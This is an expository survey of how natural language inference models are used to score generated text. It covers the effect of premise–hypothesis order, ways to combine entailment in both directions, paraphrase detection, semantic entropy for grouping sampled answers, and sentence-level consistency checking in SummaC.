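Some of this may come from the loose everyday notion of inference. If "contradiction" means only that the hypothesis is very probably false, then the premise "Ana bought a lottery ticket" contradicts the hypothesis "Ana won the jackpot". When the two are swapped, the label becomes entailment, because winning the jackpot implies that she had a ticket. Contradiction is symmetric only if it means that the premise makes the hypothesis impossible.

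### Fifteen ways to compute a score

A changed label matters to an evaluator only if it changes the score, and some scores depend on the order of the texts much more than others. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) compared five formulas: e, −c, e − n, e − c and e − n − 2c. It applied each formula with the source or a human-written reference as the premise, with the output as the premise, and with the probabilities averaged over both orders, for a total of 15 scoring rules.

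Suppose an output repeats its reference and adds an invented city. A model might give it e = 0.10, n = 0.88 and c = 0.02 with the reference as premise, and e = 0.95, n = 0.04 and c = 0.01 with the output as premise. The 15 rules then give these scores:

| Formula | Reference as premise | Output as premise | Both, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 |
| −c | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.015 |
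| e − n | −0.78 | 0.91 | 0.065 |
| e − c | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| e − n − 2c | −0.82 | 0.89 | 0.035 |

Scores from the formulas that subtract n change most when the texts are swapped, because the probability moves between entailment and neutral. The score −c hardly changes, but it does not detect the invented city in either order.

For machine translation, Chen and Eger counted how often each rule for ordering the two texts came first on agreement with human ratings and on resistance to deliberately planted errors. When they compared outputs with a reference translation, rules that used both orders came first all ten times on human ratings, and rules with the reference as premise came first all eight times on planted errors. Rules with only the output as premise never came first in that comparison. When they compared outputs directly with the foreign-language source, rules with only the output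 as premise came first three times out of 20, all on human ratings.

Chen and Eger settled on e averaged over both directions as a good choice for translation in general. The paper reports these counts but not the scores of the losing rules, so readers can tell which order tended to work better, but not by how much, or how much an accidental swap would reduce accuracy.

Summaries needed different rules. For comparing a generated summary with a human-written reference, the best rule was e − c, with the generated summary as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis. For comparing it with the source article, the best rule was −c, with the article as the premise. But Chen and Eger tried only the five rules with the article as the premise in this second comparison, reasoning that a summary doesn't have to entail its document. That is sensible, but it means that *MENLI* doesn't measure how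 a swap affects the most common use of NLI scores, checking a summary against its source.

They had also chosen the rules using the same data they reported results on, which can make a method look better than it is. To check for this, they chose each dataset's rule again using only the other datasets. Performance changed by less than 2% for translation, fell by 3.6% on average for summaries compared with references, and didn't change for summaries compared with sources. The choice of rule therefore seems fairly stable across the datasets in the study.

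### Why references and sources call for different orders

A reference translation and a machine translation are supposed to express the same content, so it makes sense to average the entailment scores from both directions. A source article contains far more than its summary, so only the article can reasonably be the premise.

A reference summary is about as long as the generated summary, but it is a harder case because two good summaries of one article may include different facts. Suppose an article reports a clinic's opening year, number of patients and budget. The reference mentions the year and the patients, and the generated summary mentions all three. If the reference is the premise, the budget counts as unsupported, although the article states it. If the generated summary is the premise, it passes, because the check only tests whether it includes the facts the human writer chose.

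This probably explains why the rule with the generated summary as premise performed best. Some of the human ratings in *MENLI* also recorded how much of the reference's content each summary contained. A good score with the summary as premise and the reference as hypothesis is evidence of coverage, but checking for hallucination still requires the source.

### Planted errors and human ratings

Chen and Eger's adversarial test uses a measure to score two versions of a reference. One is a paraphrase, and the other copies the reference almost word for word but contains an error. A good measure should score the paraphrase higher. In one example, the reference has a trade figure of more than $100 billion a year. The paraphrase has "one hundred billion dollars" in words, while the copy has $814 billion.

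The test used nine kinds of content error, such as changed names, numbers, pronouns and negations, and three kinds of language error, such as misspellings. With a reference translation to compare against, the two NLI measures scored the paraphrase above the text with the error in 85.0% and 86.6% of cases. BARTScore, the best of the other measures not trained on human ratings, did so in 78.4%. BERTScore did so in 65.3% and BLEU in 32.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On content errors alone, the NLI measures reached about 92%. They were close to guessing on language errors, as expected, since a misspelt sentence usually means the same thing.

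The advantage was smaller when the measures compared a translation directly with its foreign-language source. One multilingual NLI model reached 79.3% and the other 70.5%, while COMET, a measure trained on human ratings, reached 76.8%.

This test shows that NLI scores detect changed facts well, but it is a poor test of direction. A changed number or name normally breaks entailment in both orders. Of the nine content errors, only additions and omissions should give clearly different results after a swap. If "I love dogs" becomes "I love dogs and cats", the altered sentence still entails the original, so a check with the output as premise would miss the error. A program with its inputs reversed could therefore do well on most of the test, as it could on PAWS.

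The NLI measures did much worse at predicting how people rate individual translated sentences. Their Pearson correlations with the ratings were 0.451 and 0.439, compared with 0.676 for COMET and 0.708 for BLEURT, another measure trained on human ratings. BERTScore, which had done badly on the planted errors, reached 0.620. Without a reference, the NLI correlations fell to 0.221 and 0.149.

Chen and Eger suggest that training on many artificial sentences, such as "A girl is playing on a piano", hurts the models' performance. Their tendency to give extreme scores may also contribute. In one of Chen and Eger's examples, the NLI score was 0.951 for a paraphrase and 0.000 for a copy with one wrong pronoun. Someone rating translations might take off only a few points for the pronoun.

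The NLI measures were more competitive when summaries were compared with references. Chen and Eger averaged the scores for each summarisation system and correlated these averages with the systems' average content ratings on the RealSumm dataset. The NLI measures had correlations of 0.856 and 0.840, compared with 0.687 for the best standard measure. For individual summaries, the NLI measures had correlations of only 0.525 and 0.489, lower than several older measures.

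Averages per system can also hide the effect of direction. On SummEval, another set of rated summaries, the same measures had correlations of 0.63 to 0.75 with ratings of consistency (whether the source article supports the summary), even though they tested only whether the summary covered the reference and did not use the article. This is probably because better systems both produce less unsupported content and cover more of the reference, so a measure of coverage also predicts consistency.

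Chen and Eger also combined the NLI scores with existing measures. For translation, giving the NLI score a weight of 0.2 to 0.3 raised correlations with human ratings by 5% to 6% on average and resistance to planted errors by 14% to 16%.

### Scores that use both orders

Some evaluators combine both directions instead of choosing one, but what the score measures depends on how they are combined. *RAmBLA* (2024), a framework for testing language models as biomedical assistants, describes several options for judging whether two texts are equivalent. A strict rule requires entailment in both orders, a lenient one accepts entailment in one order and neutral in the other, and a third averages the two entailment scores.

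*RADAR* (2026), which defends question-answering systems against text planted in the documents they retrieve, notes that e and c generally depend on the order of the two texts. It takes the geometric mean of the scores from the two directions (the square root of their product), so that one low score pulls the result down. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) takes the higher of the two scores because it tests only whether an explanation is compatible with an accepted meaning.

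If a pair has an entailment score of 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other, the average is 0.50, the geometric mean is about 0.22 and the maximum is 0.95. With the maximum, the one-fact clinic summary and the copy with the invented city would both score close to 1. All three results stay the same when the inputs are swapped, so none of them can be used to distinguish an omission from an addition.

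A formula can also look symmetrical when it isn't. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's answer x with a reference answer y using

S(x, y) = ½[e(x, y) + e(y, x)] × [1 − c(x, y)] × [1 − n(x, y)]

The first factor uses both orders, but the penalties for contradiction and neutral use only one. For the same pair, c is 0.01 in both orders, but n is 0.04 in the order that gives entailment and 0.94 in the other. If the penalties come from the entailment order, the score is 0.50 × 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.48. If they come from the other, it is 0.50 × 0.99 × 0.06, or about 0.03. So the formula gives one of the two faults, an addition or an omission, a score near zero and the other a middling score.

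*Focus On Facts* (2026) provides some evidence that a symmetrical measure, which gives the same score when the texts are swapped, can be a poor measure of a summary's consistency with its source. It trained a model to give two texts similar vectors only if they state the same facts, then measured the similarity between source articles and their summaries in SummEval. The correlation between similarity and expert ratings of consistency was 0.02, down from 0.21 for the model before this training. This fits the containment account, since a measure of equality penalises a faithful summary for everything it leaves out. But the measure isn't an NLI score, and the training also pushed most pairs towards high similarity, which could have contributed to the fall.

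### An unclear order in a medical benchmark

In *FActBench*, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) had six language models summarise medical articles and answer medical questions, split the outputs into single facts and checked these with an NLI model. They write that they used the generated answer as the premise and the reference answer as the hypothesis, because "a good answer should logically entail the reference". This order is unusual, and for whole answers it would measure how much of the reference the answer covers.

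The rest of their description implies the opposite order. They take entailment to mean that the original text supports the fact, so the original text must be the premise. The NLI scores also suggest this order, because they ranged from 72% to 97% when Afzal and colleagues checked the summaries against the articles. If the fact were the premise, it would have to entail the whole article, and no single fact could do that when the articles average about 3,000 words in one summarisation task and 6,700 in the other.

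Afzal and colleagues don't explain how they counted neutral facts. If neutral facts passed, high scores would be possible in either order, but the average of 32% for open-ended answers would then mean that about two-thirds of the facts contradicted the evidence. That is hard to believe when experts gave those answers an average of 63 out of 100. The articles were probably the premise, as in Maynez and colleagues' experiment. The code is public, so anyone reusing the benchmark can check.

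To validate the scores, eight people with a medical background rated 80 outputs for factual correctness, 20 for each task. The paper compares their average ratings with the average scores from the NLI check, a prompted language model, and a combined check that accepts a fact only if both methods do.

| Task | Experts | NLI | Language model | Both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 84.0 | 85.4 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
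| Summaries for lay readers | 88.7 | 91.1 | 97.6 | 88.9 |
| Answers from supplied evidence | 87.3 | 83.0 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Open-ended answers | 62.7 | 31.6 | 88.2 | 31.3 |

Afzal and colleagues conclude that the combined check correlates best with the experts, except on open-ended answers. Its averages are the closest to the experts' for the two kinds of summary, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. If we calculate Spearman correlations from the four averages, all three methods score 0.8. Four points are far too few for a reliable correlation, and a method can match the experts' average while passing the wrong texts. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the NLI check identifies individual errors, and without a reversed run it can't show which order works better.

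### The missing comparison

A study could measure the effect of a swap directly by scoring human-rated outputs in each order and reporting both correlations with the ratings. A search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no such study. *MENLI* scored rated translations in both orders but reported only which rules performed best.

Peshterliev, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2021) come closest to testing this in *Conversational Answer Generation and Factuality for Reading Comprehension Question-Answering*. They scored a question-answering system's answers in two ways. The NLI model classified 97.2% of the answers as entailed by at least one source passage. When they instead required entailment in both directions between the answer and a human-written answer, only 48.4% passed. Most answers were apparently faithful to a passage but left out part of the expected answer or added something to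 it.

People then judged 100 answers from a version of the system that received the correct passages. They considered 90 faithful to the passage, the NLI model passed 94, and the two verdicts matched on 90 answers. These figures imply that, despite the 90% agreement, the NLI model caught only three of the ten unfaithful answers, for a balanced accuracy of about 63%.

The two-way check did far better. People judged 69 of the 100 answers correct and complete, the NLI model passed 65, and the model and the people agreed on 94. The model therefore rejected 30 of the 31 bad answers and wrongly rejected 5 of the 69 good ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 95%.

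Direction may not explain the whole difference. The first check used a passage, which may run to several sentences, while the second used a short answer, and the human judges answered different questions. Ten unfaithful answers are also too few for a precise estimate. Peshterliev and colleagues don't report the two directions of the second check separately.

More recent studies compare a single direction with human judgments. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested whether clinical trial records support sentences in generated summaries. Across 51 rated pairs, its best NLI score had a Spearman correlation of 0.304 with faithfulness ratings. Correlations were weakest with ratings of unsupported claims, which a forward check is meant to detect. A reversed run on the same pairs would have shown whether the order affected that result.

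The data in *SLPL SHROOM at SemEval2024 Task 06* (Fallah, Gooran and colleagues, 2024) would suit the experiment better. The team took part in a contest to detect hallucinations in translations, definitions and paraphrases, for which several annotators had judged each output. With the reference as premise and the output as hypothesis, an off-the-shelf NLI model was right on about 78% of outputs in both parts of the contest, with correlations of 0.661 and 0.689. It did better than every other method the team tried, including prompted language models. Because both texts are short, swapping them would reverse the direction of inference without making the hypothesis much longer than the premise.

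## Can entailment show that a rewrite keeps the original content?

A paraphrase should keep all of the original's content and add nothing, so each text has to entail the other. The same applies to most style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style, such as a more formal or less abusive one, while keeping its content. In 2009, before today's NLI models existed, Padó and colleagues proposed a measure of machine translation that used entailment in both directions to test whether a translation means the same as a reference.

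Entailment in one direction is weak evidence of entailment in the other. In *Extracting and Filtering Paraphrases by Bridging Natural Language Inference and Paraphrasing*, Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) swapped the sentences in the 183,416 SNLI pairs labelled as entailments and ran an NLI model on them. The model predicted entailment in the reverse order for only 16,300 pairs, or about 9%. For MultiNLI the share was about 34%.

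They then read 100 of the two-way pairs from each dataset and judged that 79 and 86 had exactly the same meaning. Requiring a reverse entailment probability of at least 0.90 raised these figures to 92 and 95 but discarded most of the SNLI pairs.

### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose a rewrite scores 0.95 in the forward direction and 0.10 in the backward direction. It adds nothing, but it has probably lost some of the original's content. An evaluator who wants a single number could multiply the two scores, take the smaller one, or take their arithmetic or harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of scores f and b is 2fb/(f + b), here 0.19/1.05, or about 0.18.

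| Forward and backward scores | Product | Minimum | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.525 |
| 0.525 and 0.525 | 0.276 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic mean does not reveal a failure in only one direction. It gives the first rewrite the same score as one with two middling results, and both pass at a threshold of 0.5. The other three rules reject the first rewrite. The harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller score, so a 0.10 in either direction keeps it below 0.20. The product has a different drawback, since it rejects the third rewrite at a threshold of 0.5 even though both of that rewrite's scores are above 0.5. The minimum is the easiest to interpret because it passes a rewrite exactly when both directions pass.

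### Human ratings favour the lenient rule

In *A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures for text style transfer*, Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2022) compared 57 measures on nine paraphrase datasets and ten style transfer datasets, in which people had judged sentence pairs for sameness of content. The measures range from BLEU and other counts of shared words to embeddings and NLI models. For each task, Babakov and colleagues averaged each measure's Spearman correlation with the human judgments across the datasets.

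One of their NLI models was a RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI. The table shows its average correlations under different rules and those of the Mutual Implication Score (MIS), a new measure they built from the same model.

| Score | Paraphrase | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Backward only | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.46 |
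| Arithmetic mean | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MIS | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Checking entailment in both directions clearly helps, as it did when Chen and Eger compared translations with references. The arithmetic mean works at least as well as the other rules for combining the two scores, even though it is the only one that lets a high score in one direction offset a low score in the other. This is probably because people tolerate small losses and additions. NLI scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, so the harmonic mean is near 0 for almost every rewrite with a fault, while the arithmetic mean is near 0.5 if one direction fails and near 0 if both do.

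Results on single datasets support this explanation. On PIT, a collection of tweets, the arithmetic mean reached 0.44 and the harmonic mean 0.32. On APT, which defines paraphrases as sentences that imply each other, the harmonic mean was slightly higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.81. The arithmetic mean is therefore reasonable for predicting lenient ratings, but poor for deciding whether a rewritten contract or medical leaflet is safe to publish.

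### The Mutual Implication Score

MIS runs the encoder on the original followed by the rewrite, then on the rewrite followed by the original, and joins the two representations into one vector. A new classification layer turns this vector into a single score. Babakov and colleagues trained only that layer and the last layer of the encoder, using Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of question pairs from Quora labeled by whether they are duplicates. The classifier receives the two representations in a fixed order, so swapping the original and the rewrite could change the score.

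The average gain on paraphrases was small, from 0.59 to 0.61, but the changes on individual datasets were large. Compared with the plain average of the two NLI scores, MIS rose from 0.44 to 0.63 on PIT and from 0.54 to 0.66 on another set of tweets, but fell from 0.81 to 0.59 on APT. The training data probably explain this. Two Quora questions count as duplicates if they have the same intent, and Klemen and Robnik-Šikonja point out that "How do I learn SQL?" and "Which is the best book for SQL?" would qualify although they differ in meaning. Training on such pairs should make a model more likely to accept loose paraphrases, which improves results where the annotators also accepted them and worsens results where they were stricter.

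On style transfer, MIS did about as well as the best measures, which reached 0.55. These included SimCSE, which compares sentence embeddings, and a cross-encoder trained to predict sentence similarity. MIS did well on changes of formality (0.69) and on changes between modern and older English (0.60).

Developers often need to rank whole systems rather than single sentences. Babakov and colleagues tested how well metrics do this on six style transfer datasets and found an average rank correlation of 0.93 for MIS, 0.92 for BLEURT, 0.83 for the plain NLI average and 0.10 for BLEU. But MIS picked the best system in only three of the six datasets, while BLEURT picked it in five. Each dataset compares just three to five systems, so one swapped pair can change these figures a lot.

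### When the task itself changes the content

MIS did worst on sentiment transfer, which turns a positive review into a negative one or the reverse. Its average correlation there was 0.28, while the plain NLI average had correlations of −0.05 on one dataset and 0.17 on the other. These two datasets account for more than half of MIS's average advantage over the plain NLI average on style transfer.

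When the task is to reverse sentiment, a good rewrite of "The soup was delicious" might be "The soup was disgusting". The sentences contradict each other, so the entailment scores in both directions should be close to 0. A system that fails at the task and returns "The soup was very tasty" gets high scores in both directions. People rating content preservation for this task judge whether the rewrite is still about the soup, which entailment doesn't measure. BLEU did better than MIS (0.37 versus 0.31), presumably because a rewrite that changes one adjective shares all its other words with the original.

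Babakov and colleagues recommend BLEURT for sentiment transfer, where two versions of it averaged 0.39 and 0.35. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) give a reason to doubt that advice in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*. They suspected that such measures appear to work well only because successful rewrites in existing data happen to resemble their originals. So for each original they made one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that stayed close to the original wording but contained an error.

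In one case, the original headline reports that the president of China has lunch with the president of Brazil. The good rewrite calls them great presidents who strengthen important ties over lunch, while in the bad one China's president enjoys lunch with Brazil's first lady.

On the sentiment part of this test, BLEURT's correlation with human ratings was 0.05 and BLEU's was −0.82. When Pauli and colleagues told the language model Llama 3 70B which style change to expect, its correlation was 0.80 on the sentiment part and 0.82 on the whole test. They conclude that a measure of content preservation must take the requested change into account.

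They didn't test an NLI measure, but two-way entailment has the same limitation, because neither score depends on what the rewrite was supposed to change. Two-way entailment would probably reject both headlines, since the original doesn't say the lunch strengthened any ties.

One remedy is to mask the words that carry the style. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) found that masking them raised human raters' agreement about content preservation from a kappa of 0.173 to 0.297 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). An evaluator could mask the same words before running an NLI model, but a sentence with its main adjective blanked out is unlike those the model was trained on.

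### Paraphrase as inference in both directions

Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Identification via Textual Inference*, give the two-way test a formal basis. They first make paraphrase depend on context. "We must work hard to win this election" and "The Democrats must work hard to win this election" mean the same only if the speaker is a Democrat. Let TI(C, S₁, S₂) mean that a reader can infer sentence S₂ from S₁ given the context C, and let PR(C, S₁, S₂) mean that the two are paraphrases in that context. Then

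PR(C, S₁, S₂) ⇔ TI(C, S₁, S₂) ∧ TI(C, S₂, S₁)

Shi and colleagues start from the common assumption that two sentences are paraphrases if and only if each entails the other. Under this assumption, any NLI model can identify paraphrases. Their method, PI2NLI, runs an NLI model on the sentences in both orders and labels them paraphrases only if the model predicts entailment both times.

They tested it on six benchmarks and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pairs the method calls paraphrases that are labelled paraphrases) and recall (the share of labelled paraphrases that the method finds). The table gives F1 for RoBERTa, first off the shelf and then fine-tuned on each benchmark. The last column gives F1 for the same model fine-tuned to label pairs as paraphrases directly, without the two-way test.

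| Benchmark | Guessing | Two-way, off the shelf | Two-way, fine-tuned | Direct, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 27.2 | 10.7 | 83.6 | 79.6 |
| QQP (Quora questions) | 50.3 | 53.0 | 92.3 | 91.6 |
| MSRP | 56.5 | 35.9 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| PAWS QQP | 35.0 | 61.4 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| PAWS Wiki | 46.9 | 71.4 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| PARADE | 51.2 | 27.0 | 75.0 | 74.7 |

The method did worse than guessing on three benchmarks when used off the shelf, which Shi and colleagues blame on the labels. In one benchmark pair, the first sentence says that six Democrats have qualified for a primary ballot, and the second says that six Democrats and two Republicans have. The annotators labelled the pair a paraphrase, but the second sentence entails the first and not vice versa. The model's errors fit this explanation, because it mostly rejected labelled paraphrases and seldom accepted non-paraphrases. Still,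 a few examples can't show how many of the rejections were right, and an NLI model may also misclassify tweets.

To fine-tune the model, Shi and colleagues turned each paraphrase pair into two entailment examples, one in each order. Non-paraphrases are harder to convert because entailment may fail in only one direction. They put each non-paraphrase pair in a random order and labelled it neutral or contradiction at random. The label is sometimes wrong, because a longer sentence can entail a shorter one without being a paraphrase of it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut has no theoretical justification but report that it works well in practice.

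Fine-tuning raised F1 on every benchmark, and the two-way method beat the direct one on four of the six. The exceptions were the two PAWS datasets, and Shi and colleagues suggest this is because errors add up over two predictions. If each prediction for a true paraphrase is independently right 95% of the time, both are right only about 90% of the time.

These results show that the two-way design is a good way to build a paraphrase classifier. But fine-tuning changes what the model labels as entailment, so the results don't show that paraphrases in the benchmarks entail each other. A model that has learned to accept the extra Republicans will score well on that benchmark, but it should be worse at finding invented details in a rewrite.

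### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Two-way entailment is also useful when there is no original to compare with. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) use it in *Semantic Uncertainty* to estimate how uncertain a language model is about a question. They sample several answers and measure how much these differ in meaning, since an uncertain model tends to give a different answer each time.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out these probabilities are. Here it is 0.94, which is misleadingly high because two of the answers mean the same thing. Grouping those two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which Kuhn and colleagues call the semantic entropy.

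The algorithm forms the groups by comparing each new answer with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if an NLI model predicts entailment in both directions, and starts a new group if it matches none. The algorithm puts the question before each answer, because "Paris" alone isn't a statement. Comparing with one member is enough if equivalence is transitive, meaning that A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C. Sameness of meaning is transitive, but an NLI model's predictions may not be, in which case the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

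Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the method to predict which answers are wrong. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it averaged an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wordings. For the entailment step, they preferred a prompted language model, GPT-3.5, to an NLI model because its predictions agreed well with those of human raters. High semantic entropy indicates that a model's answers are arbitrary. It doesn't detect a false answer that the model gives every time, so it isn't a test of factuality.

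### Errors in the grouping step

Kuhn and colleagues checked the equivalence test by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one dataset of short answers and 95.5% on another. A later audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) covered ten answers to each of 100 questions and found 94% accuracy. In most of the errors, the test separated answers that meant the same thing, such as differently worded admissions that the model didn't know.

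Some of these splits come from correct entailment judgments. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two sampled answers gave the date 1 October 1998 and one gave only the year. The date entails the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm separated them and reported uncertainty about a fact that all three answers agreed on.

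*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which several answers correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented details. The entailment check correctly found that the answers did not entail one another, and entropy rose almost to its maximum. Extracting the short answer from each text before comparing them solved the problem.

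Other splits are mistakes by the NLI model. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. The average NLI similarity was only 0.29, although equivalent answers should score near 1. For full sentences paired with bare names, it was 0.27.

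How the question is added also affects entailment scores. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, adding the labels "Question" and "Answer" to the text lowered entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers, apparently because the NLI model had not been trained on this format.

Wrong merges also occur. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs of answers that a small NLI model had judged equivalent and found that 8% clearly were not. A wrong split causes a false alarm by making a confident model look uncertain, while a wrong merge has the opposite effect, so a guess may go unnoticed.

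Hoche and colleagues replaced the NLI model with an encoder that turns each question and answer into a vector. They trained it to place the vectors of correct answers to the same question close together and far from those of incorrect answers. This change alone raised the average AUC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of models and datasets.

The result shows that the comparison step had limited the method's performance. It's weaker evidence against entailment itself, because the encoder was trained on answers written by a language model and the NLI model was not. Ordinary embeddings wouldn't be a good substitute either. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, a general-purpose encoder still gave the two versions a similarity of 0.91.

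### Equivalence and support are different targets

Hoche and colleagues' encoder needs to match only the fact that answers the question, while the embedding model in *Focus On Facts* is meant to match texts that state all the same facts. That model's similarity scores hardly correlated with the consistency of summaries. Its training data pair each text with a long rewrite that keeps the facts and a near-copy that changes one, such as magnesium to beryllium. The model rated the near-copy as more similar to the original text than the rewrite was in 99.58% of test cases before training and in about 71% after.

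On SNLI, the training made the model worse at separating entailment from contradiction. The difference in average similarity between entailment pairs and contradiction pairs fell from 0.224 to 0.085. The general rise in similarities explains part of this drop, but the vectors themselves also became less useful for telling the two labels apart. The accuracy of a separate classifier that used them for this task fell from 87% to 70%.

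This result fits the view that equivalence and support are different properties, since a model that checks for identical facts should penalise omissions as well as contradictions. The experiment is not conclusive, though, because the model usually failed at its own task too, so the training may have damaged it in other ways.

One summary in the test reported the main facts of an article about Chelsea and the footballer Yoshinori Muto, and experts gave it full marks for consistency. Yet its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 before training to 0.45 afterwards, because the summary left out some of the article's details.

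## Why do long and multi-sentence inputs cause errors?

An evaluator who checks a summary usually gives the NLI model a whole article as the premise and several sentences as the hypothesis. Most NLI models were trained on much shorter texts, so they make more mistakes on these inputs. A long article can also exceed the model's input limit, in which case the software drops part of it, perhaps the part with the evidence. When the hypothesis has several sentences, the model can miss a false one among true ones. It may also have to combine evidence from several places in the source to judge a single sentence. Splitting both texts into sentences makes them more like the training examples, but it can also separate a statement from its evidence.

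### Longer than the training pairs

In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that premises in the five common training sets average at most 80 tokens (words or parts of words) and hypotheses at most about 18. In a benchmark of news summaries, they found averages of 679 tokens for premises and 63 for hypotheses. Both are several times longer than the texts the model learned from.

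Many models also accept only 512 tokens, so people usually cut off the end of longer documents. This does limited harm in news, where the main facts tend to come first, but more in ContractNLI, a dataset of contracts that average 2,409 tokens, because the relevant clause can be anywhere.

A longer input limit doesn't guarantee better results. Premises in DocNLI average 530 tokens. Longformer, a model designed for long texts, reached an F1 of 0.444 on DocNLI, while RoBERTa reached 0.613 despite truncating inputs that exceeded its limit. The RoBERTa model was larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the input limit, but Longformer's longer limit didn't make up for its smaller size.

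Schuster and colleagues trained their own model, SENTLI, on all five training sets. It handled premises somewhat longer than its training examples, but its performance dropped when premises exceeded 400 tokens.

### SummaC's example

An NLI model can also fail on texts that fit easily within its input limit. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary. The document supports the first two summary sentences but not the last. When an NLI model received both texts whole, it gave entailment a probability of 0.91, apparently because the two supported sentences outweighed the unsupported one.

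Laban and colleagues instead run the model on every pair of a document sentence and a summary sentence. For the same example, this gives the following entailment probabilities:

| Premise | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
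| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in the column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of their method, SummaC zero-shot, keeps the highest score in each column and averages the results. For a document of M sentences and a summary of N sentences, the score is

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ eᵢⱼ

where eᵢⱼ is the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j. "Zero-shot" means that the method needs no training beyond that of the NLI model. Falke and colleagues had already used the same rule in 2019, with weaker NLI models.

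In the example, the score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3, or 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would be 0.985. The column maxima clearly show which sentence is unsupported, but averaging them partly hides it, because 0.67 is still above a threshold of 0.5. Anyone using the method has to tune the threshold or check the individual sentence scores.

### Using more than the highest score

Taking the maximum score becomes less reliable as the document gets longer, because one wrong high score is enough to pass an unsupported sentence. Suppose the model makes this mistake on one unrelated pair in 1,000, independently each time. An unsupported summary sentence would then pass by accident about 2% of the time for a 22-sentence news article and about 49% of the time for a 664-sentence story.

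SummaC's convolution version reduces this dependence on a single score by using the whole column. It first sorts the scores into bins. The scores for the first summary sentence are 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00, so with five equal bins the counts are 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The actual method uses 50 equal bins. A small trained layer then weights each bin's count and combines them into one score for the sentence, and the method averages these sentence scores as before.

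The layer has so few weights that 10,000 examples were enough to train it. Laban and colleagues took these examples from Kryściński and colleagues' synthetic data, in which simple rules alter summaries to create errors.

They compared both versions with earlier methods on the SummaC benchmark, which combines six collections of human-rated news summaries. The table gives the average balanced accuracy and the speed.

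| Method | Balanced accuracy | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model on the whole document and summary | 61.3% | 6,200 |
| QuestEval | 69.4% | 23 |
| SummaC zero-shot | 72.1% | 435 |
| SummaC convolution | 74.4% | 433 |

QuestEval generates questions from each text and checks whether the other text gives the same answers. It was the best earlier method but about 19 times slower than SummaC.

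The gain from checking sentence by sentence instead of checking the whole document at once varied a lot between collections. On FactCC, the zero-shot version raised balanced accuracy from 61.3% to 83.8%. On XSumFaith, which contains Maynez and colleagues' one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, accuracy rose only from 57.5% to 58.4%. A one-sentence summary has no other sentences that could mask an error, and it often combines facts from across the article, which a sentence-by-sentence check handles badly.

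The zero-shot figure of 72.1% is also uncertain because its thresholds were tuned on the test data, as Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) learned from Laban and colleagues and reported in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*. They repeated the experiment with thresholds from separate validation data. The entailment probability (e), which is the formula described in the SummaC paper, gave 75.1%. The entailment probability minus the contradiction probability (e − c), which is the default in the released code, gave 69.0%. The choice of formula can therefore matter about as much as many of the differences between methods.

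### The training data matters more than length alone

Laban and colleagues also varied the granularity of both texts. The next table gives the zero-shot version's balanced accuracy with two NLI models, one trained on MultiNLI and the other on MultiNLI and VitaminC.

| Premise | Hypothesis | MultiNLI | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | Whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
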